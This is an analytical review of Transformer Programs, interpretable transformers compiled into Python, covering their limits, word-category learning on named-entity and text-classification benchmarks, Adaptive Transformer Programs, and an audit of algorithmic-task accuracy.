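A library function then finds the nearest matching position, or the first position if none matches, and a second function copies the value from that position. The script shortens the code by merging query values that match the same key value and by removing unreachable branches. For a lookup table, it makes the most common output the default and lists only the other cases.

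The script also replaces numbers with names where it can. If a head copies tokens, its output must be a token, so the code can print "a" instead of 4. For learned word variables, the code lists the words that have each value. The outputs of lookup tables are new categories, so they have no ready-made names. If a table outputs 13, a reader has to find the inputs that lead to 13 and work out what they have in common.

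The Python program gives the same outputs as the transformer with its choices fixed. A programmer can pause the program at any line in an ordinary debugger and inspect every variable, which can't usefully be done with a dense vector. The debugger shows which value a head copied and from where, but the programmer still has to work out why that helps with the task.

### A sum of weights can't detect a mismatch

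Some limits of the design would remain even if every word had its own code and training found the best possible weights.

Suppose a program should flag sentences in which the subject and verb disagree, such as "dogs barks" or "dog bark". A head has copied the subject's number to the verb's position, so the classifier has both numbers available there. The score for "error" is a weight u for the subject's number, plus a weight v for the verb's number, plus a constant b:

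| Subject | Verb | Should be an error? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| singular | singular | no | u₁ + v₁ + b |
| plural | plural | no | u₂ + v₂ + b |
| singular | plural | yes | u₁ + v₂ + b |
| plural | singular | yes | u₂ + v₁ + b |

The first two scores add up to u₁ + u₂ + v₁ + v₂ + 2b, and so do the last two. If both mismatches score above zero, that sum is positive, so at least one of the correct sentences also scores above zero. Therefore, no choice of weights gets all four cases right. The same argument applies when the classifier chooses between two labels, because the difference between their scores is also a sum of one number per variable.

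Logicians call this pattern an exclusive-or, because the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds. It is an extreme case of a general restriction, which is that the subject's grammatical number adds the same amount to a score for every verb. Two variables with 32 values each have 1,024 combinations, but the classifier's weights provide only 63 independent parameters.

A lookup table can solve the problem by reading both variables and outputting "match" or "mismatch" as a new value. The restriction therefore applies to the classifier, not the whole model. However, the best name-finding model has only two lookup tables, one per layer, so only two pairs of variables can interact this way. An exclusive-or of three variables would use both tables, with the second reading the output of the first.

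Learned categories can also avoid the problem when both conditions concern the same word. If an answer depends on whether a word is capitalised or a noun but not both, training can put exactly those words in one category. It can't do this when one condition concerns the subject and the other the verb, because their combination is a property of the sentence rather than of either word.

### One variable can't identify a repeated word

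The program for "a1b2b2a" depends on finding an earlier copy of the same letter. This is easy when each letter has its own value, but the same head wouldn't work on text with learned categories. With 10,000 words and 32 values, an average of about 312 words share each value of a variable. A head that compares one variable can find an earlier word from the same group but can't tell whether it is the same word.

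False matches would be common. If the values were evenly spread and unrelated to each other, a word in a 30-word sentence would share its value with at least one of the other 29 by accident about 60% of the time. False matches can also hide real ones, because the head chooses the nearest match. If the real repeat is ten words back, at least one of the nine words in between will share the value, and be chosen instead, about 25% of the time. In real text, false matches could be much more common for some words. For example, if a name shares its value with "the", the nearest match will often be "the".

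The four variables together could distinguish the words, but a head can't use all four at once. A lookup table doesn't help either, because its output has only 32 values, even though it can read two variables with 1,024 combinations.

Four heads could each match a different variable and output the position they find. Lookup tables could then check whether all four positions agree. If they do, the word at that position has the same full code and must be the same word. But each head stops at its nearest match, so an accidental match on any one variable in a closer word breaks the agreement. If the word last appeared ten words back, the check works only if all nine words in between differ from it on all four variables, which happens about 32% of the time under the same assumptions.

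Giving every word its own value would solve the problem, as it does in the letter task, but the predicate matrix would then have 100 million scores to train. A head that required all four variables to match would be better, and its rule, "find the same word", would still be easy to read. Such a head could be difficult to train, though. If each of its four predicate matrices started with its weight spread evenly over 32 values, each would give a match a weight of about 1/32. The product of the four would be about one in a million, which leaves very little signal for gradient descent. A designer could avoid this by fixing the rule in advance, but would then have to decide by hand what that head should do.

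## Learned categories on real text: named entities, questions and reviews

Friedman and colleagues also tested Transformer Programs on English text, where the model had to learn which words belong in the same category, because a letter task with eight symbols doesn't require this. In one test the model marked the names in news sentences, and in the other it classified whole questions, reviews and news items.

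### Finding names in news sentences

The first test uses the English part of CoNLL-2003, a collection of Reuters news sentences in which annotators marked every name as a person, an organization, a location or "miscellaneous". The first word of a location gets the label B-LOC and any later words get I-LOC, so "New York" is B-LOC I-LOC. Words outside names get the label O. The collection has 14,041 sentences for training, 3,250 for choosing settings and 3,453 for the final test. Friedman and colleagues kept only the sentences that fit into 32 positions and replaced each run of digits with one symbol, so "19.99" became "#.#".

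Precision (P) is the share of the model's names that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the real names that it finds. A name counts as correct only if the model gets its type and all of its words right. The usual summary is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either P or R is low.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most common label for each word | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
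| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

The three models have similar precision, so nearly all of the program's lead comes from recall. The program finds about 72 of every 100 names, compared with 63 for the standard transformer.

The simplest baseline gives each word the label it had most often in training and ignores the rest of the sentence. Friedman and colleagues take the program's ten-point lead over it as evidence that the program uses context. They are probably right, especially for words outside the 10,000-word vocabulary, because the baseline gives them all the same label.

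But some of the lead could come from the categories themselves. Suppose a town appears only once in the training data, as part of a football club's name. The baseline will always label it as an organization, whereas a model that puts it in the same category as other towns can label it as a location. A program with no attention heads or lookup tables would show how much the categories contribute without context, but Friedman and colleagues don't report one.

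### Why 76.1 against 70.5 doesn't make discreteness free

The standard transformer is a weak comparison. It learned everything except its initial GloVe vectors from the training sentences, and it beat the word-by-word baseline by only 4.3 points. When Lai-Dang and colleagues repeated the comparison, their standard transformer scored 66.6, about the same as that baseline, while their Transformer Program scored 75.8. A small transformer with real-valued embeddings can easily overfit a training set of this size, and the Transformer Program's discrete choices may have limited overfitting. If so, the result shows that such restrictions help when data are scarce, but we can infer little from it about how much they hurt performance when data are plentiful.

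Pretrained models do far better. BERT reached an F1 of 92.8 on CoNLL-2003 in 2018, and later pretrained models have reached about 94. These models had already learned from large amounts of unlabelled text, and they split rare words into pieces instead of replacing them with an "unknown" token. The gap of about 17 points shows how far both small models are from good performance, but given these differences, it isn't caused by discrete inputs either.

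The comparison also changes several things at once, because a Transformer Program differs from a standard transformer in its embedding, attention and feed-forward layers, and in how it writes to the residual stream. To measure how much a discrete input lowers performance, we would want two models that differ only in the embedding, such as an ordinary transformer with and without the four one-hot vectors. Neither study includes such a pair.

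### Reading the word lists

Friedman and colleagues print the most common words for 11 of the 32 values of one variable, which they call Var3. Here are eight of them, with a guess at a label for each:

| Value | Words | Possible label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Johnson, Morris, Service | ends of names, surnames |
| 2 | Bank, York, Commission | ends of names |
| 3 | at, AT, In, Saturday, match, At | words before a place? |
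| 5 | during, leader, quoted, manager, came | none |
| 6 | Akram, TORONTO, BALTIMORE, BOSTON | names in sports reports |
| 8 | second, told, did, spokesman | none |
| 9 | Australia, France, Spain, England | countries |
| 10 | Netherlands, Finland, countries, Kurdish | countries and peoples |

Value 9 is easy to label. Value 2 includes "Bank", "York" and "Commission", which are not obviously related in meaning but often come at the end of longer names, such as "World Bank", "New York" and "European Commission". This category would be useful to a model that has to choose between B and I labels. Value 1 also contains the "unknown" token, so in this variable the model treats an unfamiliar word the same way as "Johnson" or "Morris". This is a sensible default for news text, where many rare words are names.

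Values 5, 7 and 8 are hard to describe. Value 7, for example, includes "said", "has", "other" and "shares". Words with these values are rarely names, so they nearly always get the label O whichever value they have. Their grouping therefore matters little in training and may depend mostly on the GloVe vectors and on chance. Some could still be useful as context. "Leader", "manager" and "spokesman" often come just before a person's name, but the first two have value 5 and the third has value 8.

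Even the good labels are incomplete. Someone who labels value 9 "countries" would expect it to include Finland and the Netherlands, which have value 10. A value covers about 312 words on average, but the published lists show only the first few, and for only one of the four variables. The classifier adds a weight for each variable, so a group that makes no sense in Var3 may correct for something in another variable, which readers can't see from this list alone.

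### From "at" to a location label

Locations and organizations are easy to confuse because a city's name can refer to the city or to its team. To see how the program separates them, Friedman and colleagues looked for the features whose classifier weights differ most between B-LOC and B-ORG. Many of these are the word's own variables, but one is the output of a head in the first layer. This head attends to the previous position, like the first head of the letter program, but it copies Var3, so its output records the previous word's category.

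In the baseball fixture "TORONTO AT BOSTON", the first name is a team and the second is a place. The program can pick this up as follows:

1. "AT" has value 3 in Var3.
2. At "BOSTON", the head selects the previous position and copies the 3.
3. The classifier has a weight for a copied 3, which favours B-LOC over B-ORG.

Suppose that without this head both city names score 3 for B-ORG and 2 for B-LOC. If the copied 3 adds 2 to the score for B-LOC, "BOSTON" becomes a location by 4 to 3, while "TORONTO", which has no "AT" before it, remains an organization. (The scores are invented, but the direction of the effect is the one in the published weights.)

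This is stronger evidence than a word list alone because the weight is part of the computation. Removing the copied value would directly change the score by exactly that weight. A head or lookup table in the second layer may also read the copied value, so the total effect could differ. One could measure the total effect by changing the value of "AT" in the Python program and running it again.

"Saturday" and "match" also have value 3, so the word list implies that this head raises the location label after "Saturday" just as much as after "at". A summary such as "a preposition suggests a place" would miss this. In "on Saturday Arsenal won", the head wrongly pushes "Arsenal" toward the location label. Another head could cancel the mistake by copying a variable in which "Saturday" and "at" have different values, but then the explanation requires both heads.

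### One code for every sense of a word

"York" has the same code in "New York" as in "the bishop of York". It is grouped with "Bank" and "Commission", probably because "New York" is far more common in Reuters news. If so, the code would fit that use, and the model would need context to recognize the other.

Because the classifier only adds weights, "at" adds the same amount to the location score in "at York", "at Microsoft" and "at least". The weights for "Microsoft" and "least" must be large enough to outweigh that amount, and the weights for "York" small enough not to. A lookup table could make the amount depend on the word after "at".

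Lai-Dang and colleagues list similar errors among the typical failures of their own version, such as labelling "Apple Inc." as a location. They suggest that the heads sometimes rely too much on neighbouring words and miss information from the rest of the sentence.

### Classifying questions, reviews and news items

For the second test, Friedman and colleagues used four standard datasets. In TREC, the model sorts questions into six types by the kind of answer they call for. In MR, it decides whether a film review is positive or negative, in Subj whether a sentence is subjective or objective, and in AG News which of four topics a news item belongs to. The texts had up to 64 words. The bag-of-words baseline is naive Bayes, a simple classifier that uses only how often each word occurs. These are the accuracies:

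| Task | Bag of words | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| MR | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subj | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| AG News | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The bag-of-words model scores within 1.2 points of the Transformer Program on reviews, subjectivity and news. These three tasks require little beyond the words themselves, so they provide almost no evidence of whether discrete attention handles context well.

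They do say something about the word categories. Because the program averages over all N tokens of a text, the score for class c, leaving out the heads, lookup tables and positions, is

score(c) = b(c) + (1/N) Σᵢ [w₀(c, v₀ᵢ) + w₁(c, v₁ᵢ) + w₂(c, v₂ᵢ) + w₃(c, v₃ᵢ)]

where v₀ᵢ to v₃ᵢ are the four values of word i. This is itself a bag-of-words model, but each word's weight is the sum of four category weights. With 64 values per variable, there are 256 weights per class instead of 10,000. The program's scores suggest that grouping words in this way loses little of what the three tasks need, although we can't rule out that the heads make up for some losses.

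TREC is a more demanding test. The program classifies 54 more of the 500 test questions correctly than the bag of words does, a gain of 10.8 points. It gets 15 fewer right than the standard transformer, but each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. In Lai-Dang and colleagues' rerun, the program scored higher, with 84.2% against 83.4% for the standard transformer. The two are probably about equally good at this size.

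### How "how" reaches the rest of the question

Friedman and colleagues trace how the model classifies one TREC question that begins "how many people". Because the classifier averages over tokens, they can calculate each token's contribution. The first three tokens favour the "number" class most strongly, but most of the others favour it too. For "world", its own variables favour "location", but features from attention heads raise the score for "number".

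One of those heads uses Var2 as its query, position as its key and Var0 as its value. In this program, Var2 determines where a word looks:

| Var2 of the current word | Position it copies from |
| --- | --- |
| 0, 4, 5, 6, 10, 12, 13 | 1 |
| 15 | 2 |
| 1, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14 | 4 |
| 2, 3 | 5 |

Position 0 holds the start marker, so position 1 is the first word of the question. "How" has the value 7 in Var0, and every token that attends to position 1 copies this 7. The average then counts the first word's category several times, which makes sense because that word is often the best clue to the type of question.

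A reader can follow each of these steps exactly, but it's harder to see why a word with value 1 in Var2 should look at position 4 and a word with value 2 at position 5. Both positions are near the start, so the difference may hardly affect the model's output, but the program still includes it as a rule.

### "When" and "date" as a collision

Friedman and colleagues also print the codes of common words that have the value 7 in Var0. Nine of them are:

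| Word | Var0 | Var1 | Var2 | Var3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| when | 7 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| date | 7 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| year | 7 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| time | 7 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| people | 7 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| how | 7 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| there | 7 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| for | 7 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| are | 7 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

"When" and "date" appear to share all four values. Friedman and colleagues published the table only as an image, so a misread digit is possible, but the match is plausible because "when", "year", "time" and "date" all have 6 in Var1, and no other word here does. The words with the value 7 are a mix of question words, function words and nouns, while those with both 7 and 6 look like a category for time. As with the compositional codes, the combination is easier to label than either value alone.

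Because of this collision, replacing "when" with "date" at the same position in any question cannot change the program's answer. This should rarely cause errors in ordinary questions, because TREC counts dates as numbers and both words usually indicate that class. The program could misclassify "What is a date?" if the questioner means the fruit.

The match between "when" and "date" is unlikely to be chance. The printed values run from 0 to 15, so if they were random, two words that already share Var0 would match on the other three variables with probability 1 in 4,096. Nine words form 36 pairs, so the chance of any match among them is less than 1%. The match probably comes from the words' GloVe vectors or from the training on the task.

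However, the paper's text sets the number of values per variable at 64, while the published example seems to come from a model with 16, since the head's rule covers every value of Var2 and there are exactly 16 of them. As calculated earlier, random codes would give about 763 colliding pairs among 10,000 words with 16 values per variable, and about three with 64. To judge how common collisions are in these models, readers need to know which setting produced the reported accuracy.

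### What Adaptive Transformer Programs change

Adaptive Transformer Programs, which Lai-Dang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, keep the separate variables and the extraction to Python but change how the model learns its discrete choices, how its heads select positions and how it counts.

The first change is the gradual move from Gumbel-Softmax to sparsemax. At temperature τ, the model mixes the two results:

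y = (1 − α) · softmax + α · sparsemax,  α = (τ₁ − τ) / (τ₁ − τ₂)

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are preset temperatures at which the transition starts and ends. For the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1, the mixture halfway through the transition, at α = 0.5, would be 0.833, 0.122 and 0.045. The weaker options only drop to exactly zero once α reaches 1. (An appendix gives the end values of α the other way round, which would end training on softmax. The formula above fits the stated aim.)

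The second change is the gate between hard and score-based attention. For each position, the head combines two patterns:

A = g · A_hard + (1 − g) · A_score

A_hard comes from the predicate matrix, and A_score from real-valued scores. A small network sets g from the Jensen–Shannon divergence between A_hard and a reference pattern. This divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. Lai-Dang and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of uncertainty, in which case the gate should give more weight to A_score.

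The gate probably no longer does this by the end of training. The reference pattern is a mixture of a uniform distribution, with weight τ/3, and the hard choice, with weight 1 − τ/3. The temperature τ falls from 3.0 to 0.01, so the reference starts uniform and ends almost identical to the hard choice. For a head that selects one of eight positions, the divergence between the two falls from about 0.50 to about 0.001. By then the gate gets nearly the same input for every word, so g should be nearly constant. Under these formulas, g depends more on the stage of training than on the individual word.

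The third change affects heads that count. In the original version, each matching position adds 1, so three matches give 3. Lai-Dang and colleagues add a position-dependent number to each 1, partly learned and partly from a fixed sinusoidal formula, so the total depends on where the matches are as well as how many there are. Their name-finding model has no counting heads, so this change doesn't affect it.

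### Accuracy and program length

Lai-Dang and colleagues retrained the original Transformer Programs for comparison. The scores below are accuracies in percent, except for names, where they are F1:

| Task | Original | Adaptive | Lines, original | Lines, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names (CoNLL-2003) | 75.8 | 75.1 | 991 | 916 |
| TREC | 84.2 | 83.6 | 5,520 | 827 |
| MR | 77.1 | 77.9 | 3,972 | 773 |
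| Subj | 92.3 | 90.4 | 3,065 | 1,954 |
| AG News | 90.3 | 90.0 | 1,881 | 1,790 |
| Letter–number recall | 100.0 | 100.0 | 107 | 101 |
| Reverse a sequence | 99.74 | 99.99 | 859 | 779 |
| Count each token | 99.94 | 99.95 | 199 | 189 |
| Double histogram | 66.78 | 91.81 | 586 | 513 |
| Sort | 99.98 | 99.86 | 945 | 895 |
| Order by frequency | 76.44 | 80.80 | 1,334 | 894 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.69 | 99.93 | 1,297 | 1,086 |
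| Brackets, two types | 97.98 | 98.14 | 1,316 | 1,065 |

On real text, the adaptive version is less accurate in four cases out of five, but the drop exceeds one point only on Subj, where it is 1.9 points. Its main advantage there is shorter programs, with length falling by 85% on TREC and 81% on MR but by only 5% on AG News and 8% on names.

The largest gain in accuracy is on the double histogram task, where the model reports, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does. For "abbc" the answer is 2112, because "a" and "c" both occur once and only "b" occurs twice. Lai-Dang and colleagues reported 91.81% for the adaptive version and 66.78% for the original, a gain of 25 points, but Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40% for the original. Lai-Dang and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples and Friedman and colleagues on 16,000, which may explain part of the difference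 between their results for the original. The gain doesn't show that the adaptive version can do something the original can't.

Lai-Dang and colleagues tested each change by removing it from the model that orders letters by frequency. Accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.0% without the gate, to 78.6% without the sparsemax transition, and to 78.3% without the positional values. The gate seems to contribute most, at least on this task. In a separate comparison, a model with only score-based attention reached 79.7% on the double histogram but needed 927 lines.

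### What a shorter program leaves out

Lai-Dang and colleagues count a program's active rules. Their count includes each branch of a predicate, each return statement, each call that selects positions, each call that copies or sums values, and the steps that compute the final scores. Friedman and colleagues had counted every line of the formatted file, including library functions, so their totals of 666 for ordering by frequency and 423 for the double histogram can't be compared with Lai-Dang and colleagues' counts.

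The new definition leaves out the lookup tables and the lists that assign words to categories, so the 827 lines for TREC are only part of the program. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words and four variables, the lists contain 40,000 assignments, and a reader needs them to understand any rule about Var2.

A program can also get shorter because the model is smaller. If the search for the best settings gave the original three layers of eight heads and the adaptive version one layer of four, the number of heads would fall sixfold, close to the 6.7-fold reduction on TREC. The paper doesn't list the layers and heads of its text models, so we can't tell whether this happened.

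Lai-Dang and colleagues acknowledge that two models trained on the same task can yield programs of different lengths because of their random starting points, but they don't report how much the lengths vary. In the frequency task, adding only the positional values shortened the program by 23% while accuracy stayed about the same. It's hard to see why a change in how attention heads count should simplify the program that much, so some of the reduction may be due to chance.

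A shorter rule isn't always clearer. In the double-histogram programs, one head of the original has seven branches, and the corresponding head of the adaptive version has four. In the adaptive version, positions 0, 3 and 4 attend to position 7, and positions 1, 2 and 5 attend to position 6. The reason for these groups is no more obvious than it was in the original.

### Whether the continuous parts weaken readability

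The score-based part of a head can outweigh its readable part. Suppose the predicate matrix selects the third of three words, the gate is 0.4 and the scores give the words weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The combined pattern is 0.42, 0.12 and 0.46, so the third word has the most weight. If the scores change slightly to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the predicate matrix stays the same, the pattern becomes 0.48, 0.06 and 0.46, and the first word has the most weight.

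If the model keeps such a mixture, the head's output is no longer a single category. If it picks the position with the most weight, the output is a category, but a reader needs the real-valued scores to know which one. Lai-Dang and colleagues say their extraction also covers the score functions, but the excerpts they print contain only hard rules, without any scores or gate. They don't report checking that the extracted code gives the same outputs as the trained network, so a short program could be an incomplete description of an accurate model.

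The positional values create a similar problem for lookup tables. With eight positions, an ordinary count has nine possible results, from 0 to 8, and a table can list them all. If each position adds its own real number, every subset of positions can give a different total, so there can be up to 256 results for eight positions and about 18 billion billion for 64. Friedman and colleagues warned in 2023 that learned numerical inputs might make it impossible to list all the cases of a feed-forward layer.

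## Algorithmic tasks with one-hot inputs: errors that the input does not cause

On real text, a wrong answer from a Transformer Program could come from its word categories or from something after them. Small artificial tasks rule out the first cause. Their vocabulary is only a handful of symbols, so each symbol can have its own value, as in the letter task, and different inputs stay distinct. The code for 3 doesn't indicate that 3 is less than 4, but the input always contains enough information to determine the right answer. If the model's answer is wrong, the error comes from the later layers, the classifier or the training.

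### Seven small tasks

Friedman and colleagues took seven tasks from the paper that introduced RASP. Sequences had at most 8 positions, or 16 for brackets, counting the markers for start and end. For each task they trained models of several sizes on 16,000 examples, with five random seeds per size, and kept the model that did best on separate validation data. In 2024 Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, in *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, repeated the experiment with the published sizes and then searched a wider range. The scores are percentages of output tokens:

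| Task | Input | Answer | 2023 | Repeated, same size | Repeated, best size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse | abbc | cbba | 99.79 | 99.89 | 99.99 |
| Histogram | abbc | 1221 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 100.00 |
| Double histogram | abbc | 2112 | 98.40 | 99.67 | 99.99 |
| Sort | cbab | abbc | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Rank by frequency | abbc | bac | 75.69 | 82.39 | 83.14 |
| Brackets, one type |()) | PTPTF | 99.30 | 99.65 | 99.94 |
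| Brackets, two types | ({)} | PPFF | 99.09 | 99.22 | 99.64 |

The histogram gives the number of times each token occurs. Ranking lists each distinct token once, from most to least common, with ties in order of first appearance. For brackets, T means the sequence so far is balanced, P means it could still become balanced, and F means it can't.

Only ranking is far from solved, and bigger models help little. The wider search covered models with up to four layers, 16 heads and eight lookup tables per layer, but improved ranking by less than a point over the published size.

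Scores on the double histogram task vary widely between experiments. The 98.40 and 99.67 in the table are each the best of five seeds, while Lai-Dang and colleagues got 66.78 with the same method. A second student reproduction, by Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues in *Reproduction Blog*, got 64.11. A later audit found differences of more than 60 points between seeds on this task, so the choice of seed probably accounts for much of the disagreement.

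### From 8 to 16

Friedman and colleagues found that accuracy falls when sequences get longer and falls further when the vocabulary grows too, but they published the results only as a chart. Sochirca and colleagues give numbers for five of the tasks:

| Task | Vocabulary 8, length 8 | Vocabulary 8, length 16 | Vocabulary 16, length 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse | 99.74 | 62.84 | 42.06 |
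| Histogram | 99.95 | 99.92 | 99.93 |
| Double histogram | 64.11 | 81.74 | 71.30 |
| Sort | 99.98 | 99.12 | 88.09 |
| Rank by frequency | 82.07 | 74.75 | 53.76 |

Standard transformers also get worse, but by less. In the hardest setting, Friedman and colleagues report a gap of more than 50 points between the two kinds of model. Performance on the histogram task stays high because the architecture has a head that counts matches, which leaves the model very little to learn.

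The near-perfect scores at length 8 are less impressive because there are only 19,530 sequences to reverse after subtracting the markers from the length, and a training set can contain a large share of them. At length 16 with the same vocabulary, there are about 7.6 billion. A program made of rules of thumb can do well at length 8 and fail at length 16. Friedman and colleagues found such rules in a sorting program of about 300 lines. One head attends to a 1 from positions 1 and 2, and to a 4 from positions 3 to 6. If the sequence contains that token, the classifier raises the token's score at those positions. The rule reflects the tendency of small numbers to come early in a sorted list, but it does not sort the input.

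More data helps only some tasks. When Sochirca and colleagues increased the dataset from 5,000 to 100,000 examples, accuracy on reversal with vocabulary 8 and length 16 rose from 41% to 78%. Accuracy on ranking stayed at about 75% throughout.

### Reversing a sequence with some of the weights set by hand

It's possible that the architecture simply can't express a good reversal program. Friedman and colleagues ruled this out by writing one, with two layers and one head in each:

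1. The first head finds the end marker and copies its position, which gives the length.
2. A lookup table subtracts the current position from the length.
3. The second head goes to the position with that number and copies the token there.

They then set parts of a model to this solution by hand, left the other parts random, and trained the whole model on sequences of up to 16 positions. The contents of the lookup table and the classifier weights always started random. Each setting had three runs:

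| Part that also started random | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 80.8 |
| Which variables the lookup table reads | 95.1 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| First head's predicate matrix | 99.1 | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| First head's choice of variables | 35.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 |
| Second head's predicate matrix | 37.9 | 40.3 | 18.5 |
| Second head's choice of variables | 17.1 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
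| All of these | 23.2 | 23.6 | 24.1 |

With the attention weights set, the model learned the rest of the program, including how to subtract. With everything random, accuracy stayed below 25%. For three of the four attention components, making that component alone random was enough to make training fail. A random predicate matrix in the first head made the results only somewhat worse than having no random components, so Friedman and colleagues' conclusion that a single random component is enough to make training fail does not hold for that matrix.

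The lookup table and the second head are probably useless without each other, as with word categories and the heads that read them. Improving the table doesn't improve the answer until the second head reads its output, and reading that output doesn't help until the table is roughly right.

### Scoring whole answers

All the scores so far count correct tokens, so they don't show how many whole answers are correct. A program that gets exactly one of seven positions wrong in every answer scores 86%, although it never gives a correct answer. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) therefore also reports sequence accuracy, which counts an answer only if every scored position is right.

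Lee and colleagues' audit, from October 2026, covered nine tasks. They trained 48 configurations with five seeds for each task, or 2,160 models in all. The two extra tasks, from Oosterlaar and colleagues, both involve adding two numbers of one or two digits. One of them includes letters as hints, so 9 + 99 becomes a9+a9b9 and the answer is a1b0c8. Lee and colleagues first corrected two mistakes in the inherited code for generating additions, which had turned each whole answer into a single token and limited the second number to one digit. Earlier addition scores therefore aren't comparable.

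The table gives the best model for each task. The last column is the sequence accuracy of the model they selected after trying to improve the training:

| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy | Sequence accuracy, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sort | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Reverse | 99.96 | 99.79 | 99.79 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89 | 98.60 | 98.60 |
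| Brackets, two types | 99.35 | 95.75 | 96.50 |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 | 100.00 |
| Rank by frequency | 82.89 | 16.45 | 57.60 |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 | 76.30 |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 | 84.22 |

A ranking program with about 83% token accuracy gives a fully correct answer about one time in six, and the addition program does so about one time in 37. In the addition task with hints, the letters also count as tokens, and their pattern is so simple that they probably raise the token accuracy.

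These are the best results, and typical ones are worse. Of the five models trained on addition with different seeds, three never produced a correct answer. Sequence accuracy on the double histogram ranged from 32.0% to 97.5%, even though all five models had the same information in their inputs.

### Seven copies of 4

A program can also score perfectly on a test sample and still make errors on other inputs. One histogram program answered every test sequence correctly, but Lee and colleagues found an error using a solver. For seven copies of 4, the program returned 6, when the correct answer is 7 at every position.

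The extracted code shows where this goes wrong. A counting head compares tokens with tokens, and its rule for 4 is to select every position that holds a 4, including the current one:

```
elif q_token in {"4"}:
    return k_token == "4"
```

Adding 1 for each match gives 7, which is correct. The classifier then picks the highest-scoring label from the columns of its weight file, which are labeled 1 to 6, so the program can't answer 7. The script takes these labels from the training data, where no example had the label 7.

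This gap was easy to miss. Six symbols in sequences of up to seven give 335,922 possible inputs, and only six of these consist of seven identical symbols. If all inputs were equally likely, a training set of 16,000 examples would contain none of those six about three times in four, and only about one in 28 test sets of 2,000 examples would contain any.

The missing label explains only some of the errors. Lee and colleagues ran every possible input through another histogram model of the same size and found 42 wrong answers. Six were for the inputs whose correct answer includes a 7. The other 36 were for inputs in which a symbol occurred six times. This model had a label for 6, but its training data included too few such cases to set the weights correctly.

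### Adding the missing examples

Lee and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the training data and retraining five models from scratch. In 45% of the new examples, one symbol filled at least half of the sequence, and in most of those it filled all of it. All five retrained models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly. This check covered the discrete neural models, not the Python files.

The retrained program still doesn't compute the answer in the way a person would. A single count n is enough, because a classifier that gives label c the score c·n − c²/2 always picks c = n. For seven copies of 4, the learned program counts 7, then adds up the counts from all seven positions to get 49, and uses both numbers:

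| Contribution | Label 6 | Label 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count, 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of counts, 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The plain count points to the wrong label, but the sum of counts outweighs it. Someone who read only the counting head and its weights would predict 6. The exhaustive check shows that the program is right on this domain, which would have been hard to see from the code alone.

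The same approach failed for sorting. The original models made between 4 and 20 errors on the 19,530 possible inputs, such as turning six 3s into a 1 and five 3s. Training on more repeated symbols fixed the sequences of six identical symbols but raised the average number of errors from 11 to 48, probably because the repeated examples displaced other inputs. After about 30 retraining runs with six recipes, one model had no errors, but another trained with the same recipe had 68. The 100% for sorting in the table comes from that one lucky run, so it isn't evidence that the method is reliable.

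Addition improved the most. Lee and colleagues changed how often each combination of one-digit and two-digit numbers appeared, and sequence accuracy rose from 2.73% to 58.48%. They also used more examples and larger variables, so the new mix may not account for the whole gain. The final program scores 76.30% but still outputs 31 for 19 + 22, apparently because it fails to carry the 1.

### Right counts and a wrong ranking

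For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1. The original program returns 4, 4, 1. After Lee and colleagues added examples with ties and retrained, the new program returns 4, 1, 1. In both cases they traced a counting head that feeds the second answer. The original head counts the 4s and the new one counts the 3s, and both counts are correct. The scores for the second position are:

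| Contribution | Original: 3 | Original: 4 | New: 3 | New: 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The traced count | −8.584 | −1.445 | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 | 9.036 | 13.771 |

Without the count, both programs would give the right answer, 3. In the original program, the count of 4s is the same at the first and second answer positions, so it adds the same amounts to the scores at both and helps produce a 4 at each. Some other part of the program has to distinguish the two positions, and here its effect is too weak.

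This explains one wrong answer, but it doesn't describe how the program ranks. Each program has 96 heads and lookup tables and more than 2,000 lines of code. The traced count may also feed later parts of the program, so its direct contribution to the score may not be its whole effect.

It's also hard to say whether the new program is better, because its 57.60% comes from the softened model rather than the extracted one, on a test set with more ties than the original's. Other attempts lowered accuracy. The auditors' own implementation of Adaptive Transformer Programs averaged 65.0% token accuracy on ranking, compared with 81.8% for ordinary training.

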